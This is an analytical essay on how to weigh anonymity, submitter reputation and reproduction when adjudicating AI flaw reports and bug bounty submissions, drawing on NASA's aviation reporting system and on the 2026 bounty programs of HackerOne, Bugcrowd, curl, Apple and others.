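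Suppose half of all reports are true, whether named or anonymous. Investigators correctly settle every named report, so they substantiate 50% of them. Among 100 anonymous reports, they refute the 50 false ones and confirm 25 of the true ones, but the other 25 contain too little detail to settle and are left out of the count. The substantiation rate is then 25/(25 + 50), or 33%. These two rates almost exactly match the real figures, even though named and anonymous reports in this example are equally likely to be true. If some false reports were also left out for lack of detail, the gap would shrink, and some of the real difference would need another explanation.

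One such explanation is that people report different kinds of problems anonymously than they do under their own names. Organizations substantiated between 33% and 48% of all reports in the five categories with the highest share of anonymous reports, which include human rights and workplace civility. They substantiated between 56% and 83% in the five categories with the lowest share, which include data privacy and imminent threats. Rudeness is harder to prove than a data leak, whoever reports it, so the subject matter probably explains part of the overall gap.

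Substantiation rates also vary with how people report. At the median organization, 71% of web reports were anonymous, compared with 50% of phone reports, yet 39% of web reports were substantiated, compared with 33% of phone reports. If anonymity were the main problem, web reports should have the lower rate. NAVEX doesn't separate the effect of anonymity from these other influences, so its data can't show whether anonymous reporters are less truthful, or by how much.

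Anonymity makes it harder for investigators to ask the reporter questions. Many hotlines let anonymous reporters log back in to read messages from the investigator, but at the median organization only 31% of anonymous reports led to a return visit. That was up from 26% the year before, while the substantiation rate for anonymous reports barely changed.

How much anonymity hinders the review of a flaw report should depend on the evidence. A hotline investigator often has to rely on a witness's memory, whereas an adjudicator with the prompt and the model version can rerun a failure without knowing who found it. If the version is missing, or the claim is that managers ignored a warning, the adjudicator needs to ask the reporter questions, as a hotline investigator does. Longpre and colleagues add that a developer can't easily agree with an anonymous submitter on when to make the flaw public.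 A developer could measure how anonymity affects verifiability by recording separately which anonymous reports it reproduced, which it tested properly but couldn't reproduce, and which it couldn't test.

### How the aviation system handles names

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew had an incident that foreshadowed the crash of TWA flight 514 that December, but word of it stayed within the company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a voluntary reporting program the following year. It soon handed the reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and so had no reason to punish the people who sent them. NASA's part is the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describe the procedure:

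1. A pilot, controller or other aviation worker writes an account of what happened. A strip at the top of the form holds their name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. They pass reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. If a report describes an urgent hazard, they send out an alert without names.
3. The analysts combine reports about the same event and choose which ones to study in detail. They can phone the reporter to clear up anything uncertain.
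4. After the analysis, NASA returns the strip to the reporter as a receipt and keeps no copy. It also deletes details that could identify anyone else involved.
5. The coded report goes through a final check and into a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

Analysts can use reporters' names until the analysis is finished, because they may need to call them. Deleting the name field is not enough to make a report anonymous, since a route or an unusual aircraft can also identify a pilot. Those details may also be what makes the report useful, so NASA has analysts with operational experience decide case by case what to remove (NASA, 2021).

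The reporter gets legal protection as well as confidentiality. The FAA may not use the reports in enforcement unless they concern crimes or accidents. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or license suspension if the violation was inadvertent and didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The reporter must also have filed within 10 days and have no violation on record from the previous five years. A pilot's history therefore affects the penalty but doesn't determine how NASA's analysts treat the report.

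NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023, bringing the total since 1976 to more than two million. The FAA wrote in 2021 that no breach of confidentiality had occurred under NASA's management. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA doesn't let the system's analysts hold jobs at the FAA or an airline.

It's uncertain whether aviation's reporting system would work for AI. The US railroad regulator copied it, again with NASA receiving the reports, but Wei and Heim note that only 23 of 800 railroads joined and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. They expect AI developers to be reluctant too, since they compete closely and share little about their models. NASA also has an easier task than an adjudicator of flaw reports, because it looks for hazards and passes them on without awarding money or ruling against a company. An AI version would need developers to make a promise like the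 FAA's, because an intermediary can hide a tester's name but can't stop a developer from tracing the tester's account on its own and banning it.

### How much accountability survives

Longpre and colleagues treat privacy and accountability as competing goals. Complete anonymity does make it hard to hold submitters responsible for their reports, but other arrangements preserve some of both.

| Arrangement | Who can link a report to a person | Follow-up questions | Track record |
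|---|---|---|---|
| Single anonymous report | Nobody, unless logs or details give the person away | Only if the submitter returns | None |
| Lasting pseudonym | Nobody at first, but clues accumulate | Yes | Yes |
| Intermediary that keeps names | The intermediary | Yes, passed on | Yes, if the intermediary shares it |
| Intermediary that erases names, as NASA does | Nobody, once the name is gone | Until the name is gone | None |

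If a submitter uses a pseudonym, the adjudicator can ask them questions and count a fabricated report against that name, although the submitter may abandon a bad name for a new one. A pseudonym also links the submitter's reports to one another. Each report adds clues about the person's job, writing and methods, and a single slip ties them to everything they have sent. An outside tester who files dozens of jailbreaks may accept that risk. For an employee whose reports draw on knowledge that only five people have, a second report under the same pseudonym could be enough to identify them.

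An intermediary that keeps names can do more for the employee, such as confirming that the person worked on the system, passing on the developer's questions and removing identifying details from the answers. But the developer has to trust the intermediary about the person's position and record, and a court or a thief could still obtain the name. Stored names have already leaked in peer review, when the bug in OpenReview exposed authors and reviewers. NASA avoids this danger by destroying the names, but then it can't tell whether a reporter's earlier accounts were accurate. Paying a reward brings back some of the risk, since money usually has to go to an identifiable person and bounty platforms may check identities first.

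Any of these arrangements makes it harder for a developer to punish someone personally for a malicious report. The developer can still reject the report and restrict the handle or channel it came from. If a tester has also stolen customers' data, the developer can investigate using its own logs, just as the FAA can pursue a violation it discovers without the pilot's report.

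## What a submitter's track record says about a new report

The case for reputation weighting assumes that checking a report takes a lot of work and that people who were right before tend to be right again. If both are true, reviewers who ignore track records waste effort. Each assumption has some evidence, mostly from software security. But the argument is much stronger before anyone has tested the report than afterwards.

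### The cost of checking one report

Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* estimates that a senior security engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes to check a typical bug bounty report. Elastic, which makes search and security software, received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026. Checking them all by hand would take about 700 to 1,400 hours, roughly a full-time job for those six months.

The team behind curl, a free data transfer tool with billions of installations, spends longer on each report. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that each report occupied three or four people, usually for at least half an hour each and sometimes for up to three hours. About 5% of the reports from the first half of 2025 were genuine, so even at the low end the team spent about 30 person-hours per real vulnerability. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*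 (2026), Stenberg wrote that by October 2026 assessing one issue took "hours to days". Better reports took longer, presumably because nonsense is quicker to refute.

Software can do some of this work. Elastic built an AI system that triages a typical report for about $2 and matched human decisions on 85% of 764 past reports. In a smaller sample used to develop the system, people had rejected about a third of the reports it recommended accepting. A person still makes every final decision. For a model failure, rerunning a prompt may take less work than setting up a test copy of a program, but people still need time to decide whether the output matters.

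The high cost of checking reports doesn't by itself justify ignoring newcomers. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) models an organization that gains *V* from a valid report, pays a bounty *b* for it and spends *C* on processing any report. In this model, a report with probability *q* of being valid is worth processing if *q*(*V* − *b*) is greater than *C*. If a check costs $100 and one in ten newcomers' reports is valid, checking them is worthwhile when a real flaw is worth more than $1,000 on top of the bounty, as many serious flaws would be. The stronger reason to use track records is that adjudicators don't have time to check every report.

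### How well past reports predict the next one

Most bug bounty reports are not valid. Meta's *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025) counts nearly 600 valid reports among nearly 10,000, and Meta (2025) gives almost 800 among about 13,000 for 2025, or about 6% in each year. HackerOne's *Introducing Reputation*, last edited in December 2015, gives a similar rate of 4.6% for Facebook and a rate of 19% for the average program on HackerOne's own platform.

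According to HackerOne's *Improving Signal Over 10,000 Bugs*, the 10% of researchers with the highest reputations had found 80% of the valid vulnerabilities by July 2015. This is weak evidence that a track record predicts whether a new report is valid. HackerOne calculated reputation from verdicts on those researchers' reports, so anyone who had submitted many valid ones would have a high score.

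Invitation-only programs provide a better test, since they choose participants by their earlier work and then receive new reports from them. In these programs, 85% of reports were valid or at least technically sound, a category that includes duplicates of real bugs, compared with 53% in public programs. The odds that a report fell into this category were therefore about 5.7 to 1 in invitation-only programs and 1.1 to 1 in public ones, a fivefold difference. Some of the difference may come from the programs themselves, or from adjudicators being more lenient toward people they had invited.

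A bad record is a less reliable guide to a new report than a good one. HackerOne warned that "past performance is not indicative of future results", because many researchers improve with each failed attempt, as the security engineer at DEF CON did. Stenberg pointed out that a new user whose reputation drops can open another account the next week. Some apparent newcomers have therefore already sent in a string of false reports.

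### Combining the record with the evidence

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to add new evidence to what the adjudicator already believed:

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

The strength of a piece of evidence is how many times more likely it is to appear if the report is true than if it is false. Suppose, for illustration, that established submitters are right 60% of the time and newcomers 10%. Suppose also that a plausible write-up is three times more likely if the report is true, and a successful reproduction is a hundred times more likely.

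An established submitter starts with odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. A plausible write-up triples them to 4.5, which is a probability of 4.5/5.5, or 82%. A newcomer starts at 1 to 9, and the same write-up raises the odds to 1 to 3, a probability of 25%.

| Evidence | Strength | Established submitter | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 60% | 10% |
| Plausible write-up alone | 3 | 82% | 25% |
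| Successful reproduction alone | 100 | 99% | 92% |
| Both, if independent | 300 | 99.8% | 97% |

Before anyone has checked a report, the submitter's track record is better evidence of whether it is true than the quality of the write-up. An established submitter's unread report is more likely to be true than a newcomer's plausible one. Reproduction is stronger evidence than either, so a newcomer's reproduced report is more likely to be true than an established submitter's well-written report that no one has reproduced. Adjudicators therefore have good reason to look at the record when deciding what to test first, but very little once they have seen the failure happen.

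Once the decisive evidence is in, the submitter's name should barely change the probability that the report is true. In this example, the established submitter's odds remain 13.5 times the newcomer's throughout, but when both sets of odds are very high, the two probabilities are almost equal. If wrongly accepting a report is as bad as wrongly dismissing one, so that the adjudicator accepts anything above 50%, the name can change the verdict only when the evidence has a strength between about 0.7 and 9. That range includes a plausible write-up but not a reproduction.

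The calculation also assumes that a reproduction is equally strong evidence no matter who sent the report. That is reasonable if the adjudicator runs the test, but not if the submitter only describes running it. Stenberg's slides examine an AI-written report in which the faulty function, the crash and the debugging session were all invented.

A rerun that doesn't reproduce a failure is often less decisive than one that does. Suppose the reported failure occurs in one run out of ten, and a false report never reproduces. After ten clean runs, there is still a 34% chance that the established submitter was right, compared with 4% for the newcomer. After 29 clean runs, the chances fall to 7% and 0.5%. An adjudicator who stops after ten runs has some reason to give the established submitter the benefit of the doubt, but running the prompt more times is a fairer way to settle the question.

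### What a rerun leaves open

The strength of 100 applies only to the claim that a behavior occurs, not to the further claim that it breaks a policy or causes harm.

Software security has the same problem. In November 2026, OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches open-source code for security problems, sent curl's maintainers 45 claimed vulnerabilities with reproducers (steps or small programs that trigger the fault). *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that 41 identified real problems, but the maintainers accepted only five as vulnerabilities and classed the other 36 as ordinary bugs. They had recently raised their standard for the lowest severity level, and might have accepted some of the rejected findings under the earlier standard. The sender's reputation would also have been a poor guide, since this batch from a leading AI developer had a lower acceptance rate than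 curl's average for the year.

The standard also changed during DEF CON. At the end of the first day, McGregor and colleagues stopped paying $50 for single-prompt jailbreaks because so many had arrived, so a reproducible output that earned money that day could earn nothing the next. The adjudicators also discovered that WildGuard, the filter for harmful requests, was configured more permissively than they had expected. Rerunning a jailbreak would confirm that it worked, but not whether the model or the configuration was at fault.

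When an adjudicator is unsure whether a confirmed output breaks the policy, Bayes' rule seems to make the submitter's name relevant again. If the arguments for a breach only double the odds, then with the same starting rates as before, the established submitter would have a 75% chance of being right and the newcomer an 18% chance.

Weighting a report by its submitter's track record is a mistake when the adjudicator has the full transcript and the policy. A track record helps when facts are uncertain, because a reliable person may have seen something the adjudicator can't. The submitter has no such advantage in judging whether a given output breaks a given policy. Experienced submitters may understand the policy better, but they can put that understanding into their arguments, where the adjudicator can assess it. Their records on such questions mostly measure how often earlier adjudicators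 agreed with them. If two people submit the same transcript and only one report is accepted, at least one of the verdicts is wrong.

Severity depends partly on facts, such as how often a failure affects ordinary users. A submitter may know these facts better than the adjudicator, but the adjudicator can ask for the data. Longpre and Appel recommend that a flaw report give the steps to reproduce the failure, the policies it violates and, for model outputs, how often the bad output appears. If the report lists these separately, an adjudicator can accept the reported frequency and still reject the claim that the failure violates a policy.

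### Counting the name twice

People rarely apply Bayes' rule as cleanly as in the table. An adjudicator who sees a respected name may read an ambiguous write-up more charitably, then count the name again when deciding how likely the report is to be true. Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, call this "double updating". In their model, people interpret unclear evidence using their existing beliefs, then treat that interpretation as the evidence. Two people who see the same information can therefore end up disagreeing more. They explored the model's predictions in an online experiment where participants interpreted summaries of research on climate change and the death penalty. *Updating Prior Beliefs Based on Ambiguous Evidence* describes a similar error in a task where participants had to work out which of two possible causes had produced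 an effect.

Suppose the write-up in the illustrative example has a strength of 3, but the adjudicator reads it as 6 under an established name and 1.5 under an unknown one. The probabilities become 90% and 14% instead of 82% and 25%. The adjudicator would probably feel that the write-ups themselves differed in quality.

This objection applies only to showing the submitter's name while someone reads the report. One person could still rate the write-up without the name, and then a formula or a second person could add the record once. Elastic uses a similar order to deal with a different influence, the report's own dramatic language. Early versions of its system adopted that language without checking it in more than 30% of analyses. Now a second AI reviewer scores the severity before it sees the first reviewer's score.

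Elastic's AI looks up how often the company has accepted reports in each category of vulnerability, and requires more evidence where that rate is low. Adding these rates improved accuracy more than any other change. But the second reviewer consults the same rates, so the system may penalize an unusual but valid report twice. The rates also let an adjudicator learn a good deal from a report's subject without knowing who sent it.

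### Newcomers and the group average

Unlike an established submitter, a newcomer has no personal record, so the 10% in the example is a group average. Economists use the term "statistical discrimination" for judging someone by their group's average because information about the individual is lacking. As in peer review, even an accurate average penalizes the best newcomers. The average can also be wrong. At Cosyne, for example, reviewers' beliefs about students' papers were partly wrong.

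The Node.js project, which maintains widely used software for running JavaScript, uses such an average to decide who can submit reports through HackerOne. After a surge in low-quality reports, it began requiring a minimum Signal, HackerOne's measure of how valid a person's past reports were. In February, its *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) announced that new researchers with no Signal could no longer submit through the platform. They can still contact the security team on Slack, but a first-time researcher with a working proof faces the same barrier as a spammer.

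Supporters of such rules can reply that the rules also change behavior. In the model by Laszka and colleagues, hackers who lose nothing by sending invalid reports spend no time checking their findings. Requiring a minimum accuracy gives them a reason to check. But Laszka and colleagues warn that strict limits also reduce the number of valid reports, because they keep some capable people out and make others spend too much effort on caution.

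A less drastic answer is to let the average affect how soon someone checks a newcomer's report, but not whether anyone does. The first check also helps predict whether that person's later reports will be true. Imagine that skilled people send a tenth of newcomers' reports and are right 64% of the time, while the rest are right 4% of the time. The average is then 10%. If a newcomer's first report proves true, the chance that their second is true rises to 42%, and if it proves false, the chance falls to about 6%. A program that turns all newcomers away never learns which of them are skilled.

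### When a convincing report costs almost nothing to write

The example gave a plausible write-up a strength of 3, which may be too high. *From Reviewers' Lens* describes a test in which GPT-5 judged past HackerOne reports from their text alone. It accepted 91% of the valid reports and about 72% of the invalid ones, so its approval has a strength of only about 1.3. At that strength, the established submitter's report goes from 60% to 66% and the newcomer's from 10% to 13%. Newer models and experienced people may read more critically. But many of the reports probably predate AI writing tools, so text may not have been strong evidence even before those tools existed.

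AI has weakened written signals elsewhere. In April 2023, Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short-term jobs, introduced a tool that wrote applications for some of its workers. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found that afterward the correlation between how well workers tailored an application and whether employers contacted them fell by 52%. The correlation between workers' reputation scores and employers' replies rose by 22%. They warn that this shift may favor established workers over newcomers.

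Employers may have turned to a poor substitute. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied the same marketplace and estimated that workers' visible traits, including their reputations, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. When they simulated a market in which written applications carried no information, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. A bug bounty record, which reflects verdicts on similar work, may predict more than a freelancer's reviews do. But losing one signal makes the remaining ones matter more by comparison without making them more accurate.

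Checking whether a failure can be reproduced helps at least as much as checking the submitter's record. In March 2026, Bugcrowd tightened its rules after its triage queue grew by 334% in three weeks, partly because of low-quality reports. It recommends faster triage for people with good records, and it also wants human reviewers to see only reports with a reproducible or automatically testable proof. For AI failures, the proof requirement would need an exception for harmful outputs that appear only occasionally.

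At curl, the flood of invented reports ended at about the same time. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the confirmed rate had recovered to 15 or 16% by April. Better AI tools probably contributed, but curl had also stopped paying bounties in February, which removed one motive for sending in junk. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of reports from the past few months, and that most were accurate but far too long. Producing a good reproducer, which used to be difficult, now took "just a prompt or two".

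These tools also make old records less informative. Someone who earned a good reputation through careful manual work may now forward AI output unchecked, while a newcomer with a capable AI agent may send in excellent reports. Any program that relies on records therefore has to keep updating its estimate for newcomers. If newcomers' rate in the example rose from 10% to 30%, the established submitter's advantage in odds would shrink from 13.5 times to 3.5 times.

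## How bug bounty programs score submitters and what the scores control

Bug bounty platforms summarize the verdicts on a submitter's past reports in a few numbers. Programs use these numbers to decide who may submit, how often, and whose report to read first. A gate is a rule that limits who may submit, or how much, before anyone reads the report. Some gates depend on the submitter's record, while others only count accounts or open reports. Programs added many of both kinds in 2026, as AI tools made reports far easier to produce. Most figures on the resulting surge in reports come from companies that sell bounty programs and triage, which benefit if customers believe the platforms have the problem under control.

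### How HackerOne calculates its scores

HackerOne's oldest score, Reputation, is a running total. Every account starts with 100 points and can't drop below zero. HackerOne's *Reputation* lists how many points each verdict adds or takes away:

| Verdict | Points |
|---|---|
| Resolved (the flaw was real and the program fixed it) | +7 |
| Duplicate of a resolved report, sent before that report became public | +2 |
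| Informative (useful, but nothing needs fixing) | 0 |
| Not applicable | −5 |
| Duplicate of a resolved report, sent after that report became public | −5 |
| Spam | −10 |

Submitters get the 7 points as soon as a report passes triage, but lose them if the program later closes the report as anything other than resolved. A duplicate report earns nothing if the program had already fixed the flaw when the duplicate arrived.

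A bounty adds 10 to 50 more points, depending on how it compares with the program's average. An award at least one standard deviation above the average earns 50 points, enough to offset the penalty for ten reports closed as not applicable. Because HackerOne compares each award only with others from the same program, an unusually good find in a program that mostly pays for trivial flaws can earn more points than an ordinary find in a demanding one.

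A running total rewards quantity. Leaving bounties aside, a submitter with 100 resolved reports and 100 not applicable ones gains 200 points, while one with 20 resolved reports and no others gains 140. HackerOne therefore added two averages, which it defines in *Signal & Impact*. Signal is the average number of points per report, from −10 to 7, and Impact is the average number of points per bounty, from 0 to 50. The first submitter has a Signal of 1.0 and the second has a Signal of 7.0.

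HackerOne calculates Signal only for people with more than three closed reports. The calculation leaves out duplicates, informative reports and reports that submitters closed themselves. Informative reports still counted in 2016, according to HackerOne's *Expanding Reputation*.

That change can determine whether a submitter meets a program's minimum Signal. Suppose a program has resolved two of a submitter's reports, closed one as informative and closed two as not applicable. The points total 7 + 7 + 0 − 5 − 5 = 4. Under the 2016 rules, the Signal would be 4/5 = 0.8, below the 1.0 that Node.js has required since early 2026. Under the current rules, the informative report isn't counted, so the Signal is 4/4 = 1.0 and the submitter qualifies.

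The score is also sensitive to a single judgment call. If the adjudicator had closed the informative report as not applicable, the Signal would be −1/5 = −0.2, which is below even the requirement of zero that most programs set. On Intigriti, a competing platform, the original five verdicts would produce a "validity ratio" of 60%, because Intigriti counts informative reports as valid.

### What a required Signal means

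A program on HackerOne can require any Signal from −1.0 to 7.0, or none. The numbers are easier to interpret as success rates. If a submitter's counted reports are all either resolved or not applicable, and a share *p* of them are resolved, then

Signal = 7*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 12*p* − 5

The table below gives the minimum *p* for several thresholds, with the advice in HackerOne's *Signal Requirements*.

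| Required Signal | Minimum share resolved | HackerOne's advice to programs |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 33% | Excludes only people with a consistently negative recent record |
| 0.0 | 42% | The long-standing default for most programs |
| 1.0 | 50% | A good starting point for new programs or teams that want fewer reports |
| 3.0 | 67% | For programs that need a large cut in volume; few active researchers score higher |

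Only the last 365 days count, so an old success expires, and so does an old mistake.

These thresholds would work badly for some AI failures. HackerOne tells programs to use "not applicable" for a report that contains no valid reproducible issue. Suppose a submitter sends only true reports of failures that occur in one run out of ten, and adjudicators rerun each prompt three times. If they see 27% of the failures and close the other reports as not applicable, the submitter's Signal will settle at around −1.8, although every report was true. With seven reruns per report, it would settle at around 1.3, enough to meet Node.js's threshold. The score would then partly measure how thoroughly adjudicators had tested, and a program that required a minimum Signal would count their hasty testing against the submitter's next report.

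### What programs do with the scores

HackerOne gives submitters who fall below a required Signal three trial reports, shared across all the programs whose requirements they don't meet. If any of their reports passes triage, they get all three back. If they use up all three and none passes, they have to wait 90 days. HackerOne writes that raising the threshold therefore "doesn't completely shut anyone out", although Node.js turns away researchers who have no Signal. GitHub adopted a Signal requirement in July and told newcomers to expect up to four trial reports rather than three.

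Poor scores also limit how many reports people can submit. HackerOne limits how many reports a submitter can send in a given period if their Reputation drops. Bugcrowd limits how many reports a "low-performance" account can have open in its managed bounty programs, and blocks new ones until some of those have been triaged.

Good scores bring invitations, and at GitHub they also bring more money. According to GitHub (2026), researchers can join its private program after one critical finding, two high ones, four medium ones or seven low ones. A high-severity flaw now earns $20,000 in the private program and $5,000 in the public one. Low and medium flaws also pay about four times as much in the private program, and members get faster replies. A newcomer and a member could therefore report equally serious flaws and receive the same verdict but very different rewards. GitHub wants to pay for consistently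 good work and encourage submitters to value quality over quantity. It intends the public program to bring researchers into the private one.

Scores can also change a report's place in the queue. Bugcrowd used to order reports by severity alone. In June 2026 it introduced Priority Queue Bypass, which moves reports from people with very accurate records through triage faster. Bugcrowd considers accuracy, volume and consistency over time but keeps the exact threshold secret, so outsiders can't check who qualifies or whether Bugcrowd applies the rule equally. Those who qualify get a badge that triagers and program owners can see. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) describes HackerOne's Smart Routing system, which also uses submitters' records, along with the severity of the report and the skills of the available analysts.

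Queue priority is the mildest of these uses because it needn't exclude anyone. Suppose 100 reports are waiting, a team checks ten a day, and 20 of the reports come from people with badges. In random order, the average wait is five days. If the badge holders go first, their reports wait about one day on average and the other 80 wait about six. Suppose also, as in the earlier example, that 60% of the badge holders' reports and 10% of the others are true. The average wait for a true report then falls from five days to three, but the eight true reports from people without badges wait about a day longer than they would in random order.

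Giving badge holders priority only works if the team eventually reaches the end of the queue. If badge holders send ten new reports every day, the team never gets to anyone else's, so the rule excludes those reports instead of just delaying them.

### Rules that only count accounts

Other controls don't depend on the submitter's record. HackerOne's ID Verification requires everyone to prove their identity before submitting to a paid program, and allows only one verified profile per person. Bugcrowd made a similar check mandatory for managed bounty programs in May. Intigriti wrote in October that platforms across the industry had started making these checks at submission instead of before payment. Apple caps the number of reports a researcher can have open at once. Bugcrowd also requires a CAPTCHA, a test that the user is human, for every vulnerability report, which excludes AI agents that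 submit on their own, even accurate ones.

| Control | Where it applies | Uses the submitter's record? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum Signal | Node.js, GitHub and other programs on HackerOne | Yes |
| Tighter limits after poor reports | HackerOne, Bugcrowd | Yes |
| Invitations to private programs | HackerOne, Bugcrowd, GitHub | Yes |
| Higher pay | GitHub | Yes |
| Place in the queue | Bugcrowd, HackerOne | Yes |
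| Identity check before submission | HackerOne and Bugcrowd, for paid programs | No |
| Cap on open reports | Apple | No, though researchers can ask for a higher limit |
| CAPTCHA | Bugcrowd | No |

A rule based on past verdicts repeats any errors in those verdicts. A flat cap has a different problem, which is that it limits an expert with fifty real findings as strictly as a spammer with fifty invented ones.

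According to early figures from HackerOne, programs resolved 14% of reports as valid flaws before it introduced Reputation, its scoring system, in 2014. The share rose to 20% afterward, and to 23% when HackerOne began limiting how many reports people with low reputations could submit. HackerOne attributes the improvement to these changes, but it compared different periods on a fast-growing platform, so other causes may have contributed.

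A gate can also block valid reports even as the share of valid reports rises. If 200 of 1,000 reports are valid and a limit blocks 200 reports, including 16 valid ones, then 184 of the remaining 800 are valid. The valid share rises from 20% to 23%, as it did at HackerOne, but the program has lost 16 reports of real flaws. To measure this loss, a program would have to let through a random sample of the reports it would normally block and check them.

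### More reports, and not always worse ones

HackerOne says the surge began in February 2026, when more capable AI models and tools came out. Lee, who runs its triage operations, reports that third-quarter submissions were the highest on record, up 130% from a year earlier. Bugcrowd traced many of the reports in its own March surge to three sources: novices who forwarded AI output unchecked, automated pipelines that sent near-identical reports in bulk, and security firms that, Bugcrowd suspects, were using its triage verdicts as free training data for their own AI systems. Such firms have little reason to mind a rejection, since it is also training data.

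The reports also got worse at some programs but not at others. At curl, the share of reports that were confirmed fell from over 15% to under 5% in 2025. Google wrote in October 2026 that the "vast majority" of automated submissions to its open-source program were invalid, but gave no figure. *Common AI misconceptions debugged!* (Jenkins, 2026) reports no such decline at Intigriti, where submissions grew by 328% between 2022 and 2025, while their quality dipped in 2024 and then held steady from the start of 2025. Newcomers there had always been right about 15% of the time, and AI seemed to make them faster without changing that rate. Jenkins is head of product at Intigriti, which sells coordinated bounty programs, and concludes that such programs are "more important than ever".

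Microsoft's queue shows that a program can struggle even while the quality of reports improves. In *Needle problem?* (2026), Bugcrowd founder Casey Ellis reports figures he heard in a conference talk by Joe Miller on running the queue. Submissions had grown tenfold to around 10,000 a month. The share with "nothing to fix" had fallen from a peak of 42% to 24%, but an engineer needed at least an hour to establish that a reported problem didn't exist. At the current rate, Microsoft would receive 2,400 empty reports a month and spend at least 2,400 hours checking them, which is full-time work for about 15 engineers. Microsoft handles its own reports and has no platform to sell, but these figures are secondhand and Ellis has spent his career in the bounty business.

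Intigriti's steady share of valid reports is therefore compatible with Microsoft's crowded queue. If submissions quadruple and the valid share stays the same, valid and invalid reports both quadruple, and the problems described in the valid ones have to be fixed.

### Closures and cutbacks

Several programs responded by paying less or accepting fewer reports. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April because of what it called a "massive increase of low-quality reports", according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

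The curl project ended its rewards on January 31, after paying more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019. Stenberg wrote on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that HackerOne's reputation system and settings had not been enough to keep bad reports out. HackerOne had compared similar open-source programs, including Node.js, and found that their submissions were mostly flat over the previous year, and Stenberg suspected that curl's payments had attracted the bad reports. But Node.js soon had more reports than its team could handle, receiving over 30 between mid-December and mid-January.

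The curl project left HackerOne when it stopped paying rewards, and returned in March, still without paying. The quality of reports then rose. When asked why, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Ending the rewards may have helped, but curl had not raised the quality by screening out people with poor records.

By the autumn, the volume of good reports was the greater burden. Since October 26, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities publicly on GitHub, where anyone can help assess them, and it keeps only high and critical ones private on HackerOne. Stenberg acknowledges on daniel.haxx.se that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws. As a side effect, someone who sends a genuine medium-severity vulnerability to HackerOne earns no Reputation, because curl closes the report as informative and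 asks for it again on GitHub.

Google's open-source program stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities on October 1. Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027 (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). The program still accepts reports of supply-chain flaws, which could let an attacker tamper with how the software is built or distributed (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*).

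HackerOne kept accepting reports but handed more of the work to AI agents, which now process close to half of all reports and close those they judge to be clearly spam, duplicate, informative or not applicable. Lee writes that the agents are at least as accurate as human analysts on these simpler verdicts, and that a person reviews any closure the submitter comments on. The verdicts also affect submitters' scores, so a report wrongly closed as spam would lower the submitter's score by 10 points until the submitter objected and someone corrected it.

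### The report that Apple's cap blocked

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that Apple's cap on bug bounty submissions had stopped Bynario, an Italian security startup, from reporting a serious flaw in macOS. Bynario's seven-person team had used ChatGPT to find more than 50 potential bugs in three weeks. One could give an attacker unrestricted access to a Mac. According to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026), Bynario had sent Apple eight reports in 2025 and five in 2026 before reaching the limit. The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported* adds that Apple imposed a 30-day cooldown.

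Apple told the newspaper that researchers "can easily request an increase to that limit at any time", 9to5Mac reports. It later contacted Bynario and investigated the flaw, according to eSecurity Planet's *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*. The cap therefore delayed the report but did not permanently suppress it, although Apple seems to have made contact only because of the press coverage. Bynario benefits from the publicity, and its own chief executive estimated the flaw's black-market value at $100,000 to $200,000.

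Apple's rule limited the number of open reports, regardless of how serious the next one was. Weighting by reputation might not have helped much, because Bynario's record was good but short. By November 2025, Apple had patched one of Bynario's eight reports from that year. A program that caps open reports can reduce the risk of blocking a serious one by letting submitters withdraw a minor report to make room, or by keeping a separate channel for flaws that would give an attacker full control.

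### Are gates worth the reports they lose?

Bugcrowd argues that it needs gates because its capacity is limited, and real findings wait while triagers disprove invented reports. The company also argues that "every submission must be attributable to a responsible individual", because someone who faces no consequences has no reason to check an AI's output before forwarding it. It keeps unpaid disclosure programs open without an identity check so that newcomers can build a record there. Bugcrowd sells its customers a filtered stream of reports, so it has to handle the junk itself, while a missed flaw mainly harms the customer and its users.

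Ellis disagrees with the policy of the company he founded. "If someone finds a vulnerability, they've found a vulnerability," he writes, and the risk exists whether or not the program has time for it. In his view, a false alarm wastes an hour, but a program that misses a real report loses the bug and the finder's goodwill, and the next person to find the bug may use it in an attack. He accepts gates as a temporary measure but calls them a "bandaid" as a permanent one, and would rather programs improved triage and gave researchers better tools and training.

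The disagreement depends partly on whether somebody else will report the same flaw. Lee writes that several researchers often run AI tools on the same open-source code, which produces more duplicate reports. If five people are likely to find a bug, a program loses little by turning one of them away. But attackers can run the same tools, so a delay is also more dangerous. The same is true of model failures that anyone can find with a standard set of jailbreaks. But if a nurse notices a failure in a conversation about an unusual drug, nobody else may ever report it.

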